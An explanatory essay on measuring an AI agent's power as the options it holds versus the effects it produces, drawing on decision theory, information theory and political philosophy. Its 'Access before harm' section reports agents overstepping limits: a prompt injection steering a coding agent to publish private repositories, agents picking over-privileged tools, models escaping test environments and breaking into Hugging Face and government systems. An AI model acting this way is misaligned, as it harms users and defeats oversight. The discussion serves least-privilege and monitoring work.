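# Measuring an agent's power by the options it has rather than the effects it produces

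## Power that is held and power that is used

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its power can mean what it could bring about or what it does bring about, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built measures of both. The measures disagree whenever an agent has means that it doesn't use. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew in *Empowerment*. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no wine to open, because it gives them one more option even while it sits unused and has no effect.

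An agent's *capacity* is what it could bring about from its current situation, whether or not it does. Its *realised influence* is the difference its actual behaviour makes to what happens. An *option* is an outcome the agent can reach by some course of action, and the *horizon* is the number of steps ahead over which one counts options or effects.

### The office example

An office assistant has one working day. In the morning it either keeps its ordinary account or takes an administrator key, and in the afternoon it does one thing with the access it has. With the ordinary account, the day can end in two ways, with the report filed or with nothing filed. With the key, it can end in four ways, because the assistant can also delete records or move funds. Each action has exactly one result. Every ending is permanent, so deleted records can't be restored. "Report filed" is the same ending whether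 or not the assistant took the key.

Three assistants work under these rules.

| Assistant | Morning | Afternoon | How the day ends | Endings open at midday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | keeps the ordinary account | files the report | report filed | 2 |
| Holder | takes the key | files the report | report filed | 4 |
| Deleter | takes the key | deletes the records | records deleted | 4 |

The Worker and the Holder look the same if we consider only how the day ended. The Holder and the Deleter had the same number of endings open at midday, so counting those endings can't show that the Holder did the paperwork while the Deleter destroyed the office's records.

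An agent's capacity score also depends on when it is measured. In the morning, all three assistants can reach all four endings within two steps, because the Worker can still take the key too. By evening, each is in a permanent ending and can reach no other. The Worker and the Holder therefore differ in capacity only at midday. A real key would usually last beyond the afternoon, so the example understates how long such a gap would last, but any capacity score depends on the agent's situation and the horizon being considered.

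### States, actions and policies

Many of the formal measures use a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choice over several steps. A *state* is a full description of everything the model represents at one point. The office has seven states: morning, midday with the account, midday with the key, and the four endings. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. For each state and action, the model fixes the probability of every possible next state, however the agent reached the present one. In the office, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call a state terminal when every action in it leads straight back to it, as is true of the four endings.

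A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, including states the agent never enters. The Worker's policy therefore includes an action for midday with the key, even though the Worker never takes the key. With two choices in the morning, two with the account and four with the key, there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 policies, which produce six different days and four different endings. Four of the policies fit the Worker's behavior equally well, since they differ only in what it would do with the key. Under one of those four, it would delete the records. No log of the Worker's days, however long, can show which of the four it follows.

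### Rewards and discounting

A *reward function* gives each state a number, which is higher for states that serve some goal better. Suppose "report filed" earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The Worker and the Holder then do equally well, so an agent with this goal has no reason to take the key or to leave it. If the 1 moves to "records deleted", only the Deleter earns it. Now suppose the reward moves at midday, after the morning's choice. The Holder can still switch, but the Worker is limited to the account it kept. So an agent that is unsure what it will want later has a reason to take a key it has no use for now.

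The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The report is filed at step two and stays filed, so an assistant that gets a reward of 1 for each step the report is filed receives a total of γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + …, or γ²/(1 − γ). This total is 8.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.5 when γ is 0.5.

Discounting also affects whether an agent gathers access. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 1 for every step in which the records stay deleted, and a reward of 0.2 for being at midday with its ordinary account. At γ = 0.9 the key is worth 8.1 to it and the account 0.18, so it takes the key. At γ = 0.1 the key is worth about 0.011 and the account 0.02, so it keeps the account. As Turner and colleagues note, an agent in the limit of γ = 0 chooses the best next state, and access that brings reward only later does not affect its choice.

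### Entropy and mutual information

A second group of measures comes from information theory and gives its answers in bits. *Entropy* measures how uncertain one is about something before observing it. If an outcome X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Four equally likely endings have an entropy of 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify one of them. Two equally likely endings have 1 bit, and a certain ending has 0. Uneven odds give values in between. Suppose an assistant takes the key, then files the report on 97 days in 100 and brings about each of the other three endings on one day in 100. Its endings have an entropy of about 0.24 bits, though at midday it has the same four options as an assistant that picks among them by rolling a die.

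*Mutual information* measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another. It is the drop in entropy,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Let X be the afternoon action and Y the ending. If an assistant with the key picks its action at random, the ending is uncertain by 2 bits before one sees the action and by 0 bits afterwards, so the action carries 2 bits about the ending. With the ordinary account the same exercise gives 1 bit. Now break the office's computer, so that it ignores the assistant and picks one of the four endings at random. The endings still have 2 bits of entropy, but the action carries no information about them. Entropy includes noise, and mutual information leaves it out.

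Mutual information alone cannot show whether an action caused a result. If a manager wipes the records herself on certain days, and only on those days tells the assistant to press a button that does nothing, the button presses will correlate perfectly with the wiped records. Salge and colleagues therefore use what happens when one intervenes to set the action, which is a stricter test than observing that actions and results occur together.

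Mutual information also depends on how the agent picks its actions. The Holder always files and the Deleter always deletes, so each one's ending is certain beforehand and its action carries 0 bits, even though the Deleter's action destroys the records. Empowerment measures capacity instead, by taking the maximum mutual information over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

### Access before harm

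Concern about AI makes the distinction important in practice. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) argue in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that people need a measure of power both to recognise an AI system that is amassing it and to track how much of it humans keep.

Some ordinary software closely resembles the Holder. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. A user asks it to summarise the open issues of one repository, which takes two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The summary can be the same with a narrow token or a broad one, but the difference mattered in a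 reported attack. A malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented this. The unused access was dangerous even without any bad intention on the agent's part, because someone else's instruction could make the agent use it.

Some agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests whether language-model agents pick a high-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would do, and whether they escalate after a temporary failure. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose the over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, according to Parkinson and colleagues' summary of the results. The tools were simulated and the tasks were built so that the lower-privilege tool was enough, so the rate in deployed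 systems could be quite different. A preference for power is one of several possible explanations for the agents' choices, but the choices alone cannot establish it.

People also hand over keys readily. One vendor's users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, according to Parkinson and colleagues. The standard remedy in computer security is the principle of least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to autonomous agents, which should have the minimum access that their current task requires, adjusted as the task changes. In the office, an agent whose only job that day is to file a report would get no key. The rule limits what an agent is able to do, so it applies equally to the Holder and the Deleter, even before anyone knows which one the agent is.

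Unused access is so common, though, that it is poor evidence of bad intent. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis of cloud systems in which the accounts of people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. An organisation that flagged every excess permission would find them almost everywhere, mostly among Holders who never become anything else. It would learn how much could go wrong, but very little about where something is about to go wrong.

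Recent incidents at OpenAI suggest why it is still worth checking an agent's options before it does serious damage. In July 2026 the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on the signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those breakouts had effects of their own, so they are not a clean example of unused power. But a model that leaves its test environment can reach things it could not reach before, and an evaluator who waits for serious damage will miss that change.

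Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* recounts that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public healthcare spending got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and three other government systems. OpenAI took almost three months to notify the Australian government. The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems with individual claims. The incident looks minor if judged by the data in the portal, but less so if judged by what an agent with access to four government systems could do next.

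The same gap appears when the power belongs to people. Suppose the assistant files the report and, on the way, cancels the office manager's own access to the records. The day ends as it would have anyway, but the manager can do less than she could that morning. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this at the scale of an economy. Consumer spending currently makes up around 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so what people want and what they can do drive most of what gets made. If AI systems took over the work and a growing share of the decisions, people might stay wealthy through capital ownership or redistribution while their influence over the economy shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that growth could mask it. They present it as a scenario and do not measure it, but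 income statistics would be the wrong way to check for it, since incomes could rise throughout.

An AI system can narrow what a person can do without using any tools. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that only sends messages, and calls for a definition of power that includes messages that close off options without changing what happens. For instance, a manager might take an assistant's advice and let a signing certificate lapse in a year when she doesn't need it. Her year goes exactly as it would have otherwise, and she discovers the loss later, when she has to sign a document.

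## Deciding whether to measure capacity or effects

Philosophers and political scientists argued over this choice long before it arose for computer programs. David Hume took the most extreme position in *Of property and riches*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He called the distinction between a power and its exercise "entirely frivolous" and held that nobody has an ability unless they use it. On this view, the Holder never had the power to delete the records, because it filed the report instead. Hume based this claim on his account of causes. According to *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, he thought the idea of power comes only from seeing one kind of event regularly accompany another, and from the mind's habit of passing from one to the other.

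Hume admitted that people don't feel this way about power. Suppose an unarmed man in the street passes an enemy who carries a sword. The man doesn't think he is in his enemy's power, because fear of the magistrate restrains the enemy as well as chains would. If the enemy could punish him without fear of punishment in return, the man would consider himself a subject. The only difference Hume found between the cases is that experience shows the restrained enemy will never strike, while the unrestrained one possibly or probably will. He concluded that in ordinary life, "power" refers to its actual or probable exercise.

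This gives the agent's options weighted by how likely it is to use them, which differs from both capacity and realised influence. An insurer would want that number. But the weights have to come from past behaviour, of which a new AI system has very little. The weights can also change while the options stay the same. In the GitHub attack, the malicious instruction changed what the coding agent was likely to do, but its token allowed the same actions as before.

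### Dahl's test by observed decisions

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed a definition that researchers could apply to data. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities,

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

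Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a professor's polite request leaves that chance unchanged, then M, the change in probability, is 0 and the request gives the professor no power. If a threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son swimming instead, M is negative, whatever the father intended.

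Dahl's definition contains the word "can", and M measures the effect the threat would have whether or not the professor ever makes it. So the formula can measure capacity as well as effects. It becomes a measure of exercised power only when someone estimates the probabilities from what people have done. Dahl showed how unreliable those estimates can be when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They needed to know what each senator had done before each vote, but no such record existed, so they used the senator's own vote instead.

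This created what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes that way will rank at the top, although the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. Similarly, an AI assistant that guesses what a manager has already decided and recommends it will seem to have great influence over her. Dahl's remedy was to count chameleon behaviour as doing nothing, but this requires observations from before the vote, which he expected to be scarce almost everywhere.

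The method mattered because of a dispute about who ran American cities and the country. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had argued that a small group held positions from which they could make the major decisions, and that holding these positions mattered more than whether they actually made the decisions. Dahl replied in 1958 that testing such a claim requires a fair sample of key decisions in which the supposed elite wants something that others oppose, and that the elite must regularly win for the claim to hold. He then studied urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations in New Haven, and he and his followers concluded from such studies that different groups prevailed on different issues.

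### Two fallacies about power

Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, argues that this research mistook power for winning. He draws on two fallacies described by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. The *exercise fallacy* equates a power with its use, as Hume did, and Lukes argues that Dahl commits it too. The *vehicle fallacy* equates a power with the means of exerting it, such as money, weapons or votes. Lukes's examples are the United States in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, where military superiority did not amount to power over events. He accepts victories and resources as evidence of power but distinguishes them from the power itself.

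Both mistakes are easy to make with software. An auditor who clears an assistant because its logs show no damage equates its power with its record. Adding up its permissions instead equates power with a vehicle, and the total can be too high. Sixteen tools that can write to a repository add little power if the agent can't operate them, or if a second person has to approve every change. In the office example, the key gives the assistant four options only because the model specifies what each action does.

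Keith Dowding (2008) argues in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that counting resources is not a fallacy if they are measured relative to their distribution. The power of money, for instance, depends on how much everyone else has. His argument seems right, but it concedes much of the objection to counting resources alone. To know how much power a key gives an agent, an auditor has to know who else has keys, who can revoke them and what those people would do. An auditor who knows all this has already worked out most of what the agent could bring about.

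In the first version of his book, written in the early 1970s, Lukes said that A exercises power over B when A affects B contrary to B's interests. He later called this a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use or need to use, and because people can have power that serves others' interests. His clearest case of power without action is self-censorship. Writers under an authoritarian regime leave out what they expect the censor to punish, so the censor rarely has to intervene. A count of interventions would therefore be near zero where the censor is most powerful.

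### What evidence could show unused power

Empirically minded researchers objected that if power can operate without any visible decision, an analyst who finds no sign of control can always suppose that it is well hidden. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had argued that the powerful also keep issues off the agenda, which later writers discussed as "nondecisions". Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, objected that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on the idea, including those who introduced it. He argued that the necessary data were hard or impossible to get, and that even the available data would not support sensible conclusions. Under such criticism, Bachrach and Baratz accepted that their second kind of power required some observable conflict. Lukes answers that a failure to detect hidden power may only mean that researchers lack the tools, but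 he still wants them to look for observable mechanisms and for ways to disprove claims of hidden power.

Wolfinger's objection is weaker when applied to software. Nobody can rerun New Haven's history with a different mayor, but an engineer can test a claim about capacity by copying the office's computer system, giving the assistant the key and seeing whether a delete command works, without risking any real records. The engineer can also read the assistant's permissions. It is harder to establish whether an AI system has the skill to use its access, since it may fail at a task under one set of instructions and succeed under another.

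Such a test has to specify the circumstances. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss distinguished *ability*, which an agent can use across a range of normal conditions, from *ableness*, which is what it can do here and now. A trained assistant that knows how to delete records still has that ability when the network is down, but it lacks the ableness. Capacity, as defined in the previous section, depends on the agent's current situation, so it is close to ableness. An office deciding whether to hand over a key needs to know about ableness, but a company deciding whether to release a model to thousands of offices has to consider ability, because it can't know what each office will connect the model to.

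Comparing two agents' capacity is harder when neither has all of the other's options. The Holder's four endings at midday include both of the Worker's, so the Holder has more capacity however one values the endings. But if one assistant can file, do nothing or delete records, and another can file, do nothing or move funds, neither set contains the other and counting gives a tie. Lukes says that such comparisons always need a judgement about which outcomes matter more. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who can't, even if the latter has a wider choice of lesser sentences. Dahl, on the other side of the dispute, also found no single scale for comparing different kinds of influence. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students near his office from overstaying the parking limit.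 He saw no way to decide who had more power without being arbitrary.

### Votes, swings and luck

Voting rules let us calculate capacity exactly and see how far it can differ from both resources and results. Suppose three parties share 100 seats. Ash has 50, Birch has 49 and Cedar has 1. A motion needs 51 votes to pass. A party has a *swing* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it.

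| Winning coalition | Seats | Parties with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 99 | Ash, Birch |
| Ash and Cedar | 51 | Ash, Cedar |
| Ash, Birch and Cedar | 100 | Ash |

Birch and Cedar together have only 50 seats and lose. In the coalition of all three, either Birch or Cedar can leave without changing the result, so Ash has 3 swings and Birch and Cedar have 1 each. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who published *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* in 1965, measures voting power by these swings. Ash has 60% of them, and Birch and Cedar have 20% each. Birch has 49 times as many seats as Cedar but the same voting power, so anyone who infers power from seats commits the vehicle fallacy.

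The index uses only the rules of the vote, not what the parties want, and treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Dowding reports a similar view from Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler, who hold that power lies in the rules of a game, before anyone assigns preferences to the players. In Dowding's terms, which preferences the players then have is a matter of luck.

The political theorist Brian Barry separated luck from power in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980). In Barry's terms, success is how often people get the outcome they want. Luck is the part of that success they would have had without trying, and decisiveness is the part that trying adds. Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano adapted these terms to voting in *Assessing Success and Decisiveness in Voting Situations* (2005). A voter is successful if the result matches their vote. A successful voter is decisive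 if the result would have changed had they voted the other way, and lucky otherwise.

These quantities depend on how the parties actually vote. The table compares two cases. In one, all three parties vote by tossing separate coins. In the other, Ash and Birch toss coins and Cedar copies Ash.

| Party | Separate coins: successful | Decisive | Lucky | Cedar copies Ash: successful | Decisive | Lucky |
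|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 7/8 | 6/8 | 1/8 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Birch | 5/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cedar | 5/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Once Cedar starts copying Ash, Cedar wins every vote, mostly through luck. Birch still wins half the time but never decides anything, because its vote matters only when Ash and Cedar disagree. The rules haven't changed, so Cedar and Birch each still have a Banzhaf share of 20%. In Morriss's terms, Birch has kept its ability but lost its ableness. Ranking the parties by victories would put Cedar level with Ash, as in Dahl's chameleon example, while looking only at the rules would miss that Birch currently has no say.

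It isn't always obvious whether someone who succeeds without effort is powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund, in *Power and Luck*, quote a proposal that luck is a separate concept from power because it lets some people get what they want without trying. Yet Lukes treats the censor, who also gets what he wants without trying, as especially powerful. One can usually tell the cases apart by asking whether the beneficiary would still get their way if they wanted something else. The censor would, since writers would soon supply satire if he came to like it. Birch is merely lucky when Ash and Cedar vote together for what it wants, because the result would stay the same if Birch changed its mind.

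### Causing and enabling

Now suppose the assistant can't take the key itself. The office manager hands it over, and the assistant deletes the records. Under the *but-for test*, common in law, an act counts as a cause if the result would not have happened without it. The manager's act, which made the deletion possible, and the assistant's, which carried it out, both pass this test. The company's decision to buy the database also passes. A measure of influence that counted all three equally would be of little use to an investigator.

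H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), described how lawyers and ordinary speakers narrow the list of possible causes. They look for something abnormal in the circumstances, or for a free, deliberate and informed human act. When one person makes a harmful act possible and another freely chooses to do it, people usually say that the second person caused the harm and the first provided an opportunity. Providing an opportunity can still make someone liable, for instance if their job was to keep a door locked. Hart and Honoré wrote about people, and their rule doesn't settle whether an AI assistant's choice can count as free and informed. If it can't, the manager who gave the assistant the key looks more like someone who switched on a dangerous machine.

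In *Causes versus Enabling Conditions* (1991), the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick explained the same distinction by the set of cases people compare. They proposed that people judge a factor to be a cause when, within that set, the effect is more likely with the factor than without it. This difference in likelihood has the same form as Dahl's M. A factor that is present in all of those cases, but makes a difference in a wider set, is an enabling condition. For example, a dropped cigarette is a cause of a house fire, while oxygen is an enabling condition.

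Suppose an assistant deletes records on 5 of the 100 days when it has the key and on none of the 100 days when it doesn't. An investigator who compares only the days with the key will conclude that the assistant's choice caused the deletions, because the choice varied while the key was always present. A security engineer who compares all 200 days will conclude that the key was also a cause, because it raised the chance of deletion from 0 to 5%. They agree on the facts but make different comparisons because the investigator wants to know whose conduct went wrong and the engineer wants to know which access policy to adopt.

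The but-for test has a separate weakness when there is a backup. Suppose two assistants have keys, and the second will delete the records at noon if they still exist. The first deletes them at eleven. The records would have disappeared without the first assistant's act, so the test wrongly excludes that act as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl address such cases in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They define *actual causation* (what caused this particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events like it) using equations that state how each variable depends on others. Roughly, an act is a cause if the result depends on it when we hold certain other facts fixed. Here we hold fixed the fact that the second assistant did not delete anything. The records would then survive if the first assistant refrained, so its deletion was an actual cause.

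This repairs the but-for test but does not separate causing from enabling. In the same story, the manager who gave the first assistant its key also counts as an actual cause, because the assistant could not have deleted anything without it. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock later added a ranking by normality in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015), so that departures from what is usual or expected count as better candidates for causes. If people in the office routinely hand over keys, the manager's act ranks low. But the verdict then depends on the office's routine, so managers in an office with careless habits would look less responsible.

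### Measuring realised influence

The simplest measure of realised influence compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The result depends on which alternative we choose. If we compare the Deleter's afternoon with doing nothing, the Deleter's influence is the loss of the records, but it also includes the missing report if we compare the afternoon with filing the report. If a colleague would have filed the report anyway, the Holder's filing made no difference to how the day ended. When outcomes are uncertain, we compare their probabilities, as Dahl did.

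A measure from information theory avoids choosing one alternative by averaging over the actions that the agent takes. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined *information flow* in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2008). It resembles the mutual information of the previous section, but it uses the probability of a result y when someone sets the action to x from outside, written p(y|do(x)). In the simplest case it is

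Σ p(x) Σ p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / p\*(y) ],

where p\*(y) is the average of p(y|do(x)) over the agent's actions. In the earlier example of the dead button, if the manager wipes the records on half of all days, the button presses and the wiped records share 1 bit of mutual information, but the flow is 0.

For the assistant that takes the key and files on 97 days in 100, the flow equals the entropy of its endings, about 0.24 bits, while its empowerment is 2 bits. Flow, like mutual information, is zero for an assistant that always does the same thing, however much damage it does. Here are the three assistants from the office example, each with a fixed habit.

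| Assistant | Endings open at midday | Day's end, compared with doing nothing in the afternoon | Information flow to the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 2 | report filed | 0 bits |
| Holder | 4 | report filed | 0 bits |
| Deleter | 4 | records deleted | 0 bits |

Only the comparison with doing nothing identifies the Deleter. Information flow measures how much the variation in an agent's choices affects what happens, which is useful for studying an agent that responds to its surroundings, but it doesn't measure harm. Effective empowerment also depends on the agent's policy. A later section applies it to the logs of language-model agents.

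Natasha Jaques and colleagues used a similar idea to measure one agent's influence on another in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They compared the probabilities of the second agent's next action, given what the first had just done, with the average of those probabilities over everything the first might have done. They defined influence as the gap between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and gave agents extra reward for influencing others. In two simulated games about shared resources, agents trained this way earned more as a group than agents trained without the extra reward, and one learned to use its movements to signal the presence of apples. The reward does not distinguish helpful from harmful influence, so the good result depended partly on the games.

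Influence measured in bits can fall while Dahl's M stays the same. Suppose a manager approves a payment with probability 0.9 if the assistant recommends it and 0.1 if it doesn't, so M is 0.8. If the assistant recommends half of all payments, each recommendation has an influence of about 0.53 bits by Jaques and colleagues' formula. If it recommends 99 in 100, a typical recommendation has an influence of only about 0.0005 bits, because the manager's approval was already predictable. M is still 0.8, and she is just as ready to follow the advice. An evaluator who worries that people defer too much to an AI adviser should therefore report M, or a similar measure, alongside any average in bits.

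### Which one to measure

For prevention and for decisions about access, one should measure capacity. Morriss called this the practical use of the idea of power, since people need to know what others could do to them or for them. Lukes repeats a remark by Barry that the powerful people in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. The measure should include what the agent can do under unusual instructions and pressures, and give more weight to outcomes that people can't reverse. One should also measure capacity when assessing people's own power. Ratings of a chatbot conversation's disempowerment potential, for example, concern what it could do to a user's control over their life, before anyone has established harm.

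Effects are the right measure for assigning blame or assessing damage. Morriss points out that people hold each other responsible for actions and omissions, not for powers. The Holder could have deleted the records but didn't, so it bears no blame for a deletion. Capacity still matters, because an agent can clear itself by showing that it couldn't have committed the act. If the records are missing, the Worker can show that its ordinary account couldn't have deleted them, while the Holder needs its logs to show that it didn't. Lukes adds that the powerful are answerable for harms they could have prevented. A manager who knew what was coming and could have revoked the Deleter's key at midday is therefore answerable, even though she deleted nothing herself.

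Monitoring needs both measures, because only the capacity measure changes when a Worker becomes a Holder, and only the effects measure changes when a Holder becomes a Deleter. Someone who watches an agent over months should record its options and actions separately, because a single combined score could stay level if the agent gained access but temporarily behaved better.

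## Counting the outcomes an agent can reach

The simplest measure of capacity is the number of different outcomes an agent can bring about within the horizon. At midday in the office example, the Worker scores 2, and the Holder and the Deleter score 4. These scores come from trying every action in the agent's current state, repeating this from each resulting state until the horizon runs out, and counting the distinct final states. Two routes to the same state count once, so the assistant's six possible days give only four outcomes.

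Economists have studied such counts mainly as measures of freedom of choice, which is close to capacity. Amartya Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought that a citizen who can't afford something should be said to lack power, not freedom. Sen replies that the word may not matter, as long as one gives enough weight to what people can actually do. Standard economic theory gives this little weight. It values the set of things a consumer could buy only by the one she picks, so losing every other option leaves her no worse off. By that standard, the Worker and the Holder are in the same position.

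### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how one could rank sets of options if the ranking had to satisfy three plausible conditions, or axioms. Write A ≿ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if they offer the same. In the notation of Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, the axioms are:

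1. {x} ∼ {y}. All sets with a single option are equal, since none of them offers any choice.
2. {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}, for any option z in neither set. Adding the same new option to both sets, or removing it from both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

The ranking must also be transitive, so if A is at least as free as B, and B is at least as free as C, then A is at least as free as C. Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking meets these conditions, the one in which A ≿ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

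The office's four endings show why. By the first axiom, {filed} ∼ {deleted}. By the third, adding "nothing filed" to both gives {filed, nothing} ∼ {deleted, nothing}. The first axiom also gives {nothing} ∼ {moved funds}, and adding "deleted" to both gives {deleted, nothing} ∼ {deleted, moved funds}. By transitivity, {filed, nothing} ∼ {deleted, moved funds}, although these sets have no ending in common. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally. By the second axiom, {filed, nothing} ≻ {filed}, and adding the same options to both sides shows that sets of three rank above sets of two, and sets of four above sets of three.

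Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened each axiom to test how much it contributes. If adding a second option must only not reduce freedom, just one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets are equal. If the third axiom applies only when one adds options, and not when one removes them, the possible rankings also include counts that stop at some number k. An agent with more than k options then has no more freedom than one with exactly k. With k = 2, the Worker and the Holder would tie. All of these rankings still depend only on the number of options, and Foster concludes that this is mainly due to the first axiom. That axiom treats all single options as equal, which leaves almost nothing to measure except how many there are. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

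### Duplicates, grain and horizon

If the Worker can save the report in any of ten file formats, it has 11 endings, far more than the 4 of a Holder in an office that uses one format. A Holder in the same office as the Worker still has more endings, but only 13 to 11. These duplicates count because of the third axiom. A report in one format and a deleted database are equal as single options. Adding the report in a second format to each leaves the two sets equal under the axiom, even though one of them offers only a choice of format.

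In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a ranking that avoids this. As Ryan describes it, one decides which pairs of options are similar, then sorts the options into as few groups of similar options as possible and compares the number of groups. The ten formats would form one group. But this method treats similarity as all or nothing. Losing one record may be similar to losing two, and losing two to losing three, while losing one is nothing like losing a thousand. The number of groups then depends on how large a difference still counts as similar.

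The *grain* of a model is how finely it distinguishes outcomes, and changing it can change the count even when nobody adds an option. Suppose the office has ten records and the model tracks each one separately. An assistant that can delete any selection of them has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to delete something, so the Holder's score rises from 4 to 1,026 while the Worker's stays at 2. The grain can also break the earlier tie between an assistant that can delete records and one that can move funds, putting the first far ahead if the model describes records in detail, or the second if it describes payments in detail. But no change of grain can put the Worker ahead of the Holder, because the Holder has all of the Worker's options.

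A longer horizon can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an assistant can take either a temporary key or a training place. The key lets it reach any one of four permanent outcomes that afternoon. The training place lets it earn one of two certificates that afternoon, and each certificate leads to its own three possible outcomes the next day. The key leads 4 to 2 if we count the outcomes reachable that afternoon, but the training place leads 6 to 4 if we count those reachable the next day.

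If the horizon always ends at the same moment, such as that evening, an agent's count can never rise within a fixed model, because any ending it can reach at midday was already reachable in the morning. Taking the key therefore keeps the count at four, while keeping the ordinary account lowers it to two. An auditor who watches for a rise would miss the assistant taking the key. If the horizon moves with the agent and is always one step ahead, the count does rise, from two states in the morning to four at midday with the key.

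Counting also assumes that the agent controls which outcome it gets. Foster credits this point to Walter Bossert, who noted that Pattanaik and Xu do not account for uncertainty. When the broken computer picks endings at random, a careless count still gives 4, although the assistant can't bring about any particular ending. Empowerment, covered in the next section, is 0 in this case.

### Options that are worth nothing

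Sen objected to the count soon after Pattanaik and Xu published it. In *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991), he found it odd that a choice among three things a person considers bad, awful and gruesome should give her as much freedom as one among three she considers good, excellent and superb. He was objecting to the first axiom, which ignores what the options are. A defender of counting could reply that the value of the options affects how much freedom is worth but not how much of it there is. Sen himself had separated those questions in his 1987 lecture. His 1991 objection is stronger, because he claims that one can't judge even the amount of freedom without considering what people have reason to want.

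Measuring an AI system's power requires deciding whose values determine which options count. Deleting the records may be useless to an assistant whose only task is the report, but it matters a great deal to the office. If an auditor counted only the options the assistant had a use for, the Holder would score the same as the Worker.

The usual economic alternative makes this mistake because it ranks a set of options by its best item. If filing the report is the best option for both the Worker and the Holder, they tie, however much damage the Holder's key allows. Foster describes a compromise by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, which ranks one set above another only when it is at least as large, its best item is at least as good, and it is better on at least one of the two. This ranks the Holder above the Worker but leaves many other pairs unranked.

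Foster also considers a menu from which a person's mortal enemy will choose. The person should want the menu whose worst item is least bad, and adding options can make the outcome worse but never better. The user of the hijacked coding agent was in roughly this position, since the attacker used an instruction to choose among the actions the user's token allowed. An office worried about such attacks should therefore look at the worst outcome an assistant can reach, which is an unfiled report for the Worker and deleted records or missing funds for the Holder.

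### Diversity and the value-free reply

One response to these problems is to measure how different the options are. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed this idea in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They give each feature an option might have a weight, and a set scores the total weight of the features that at least one of its options has:

v(A) = Σ λ_f, summed over every feature f found in A.

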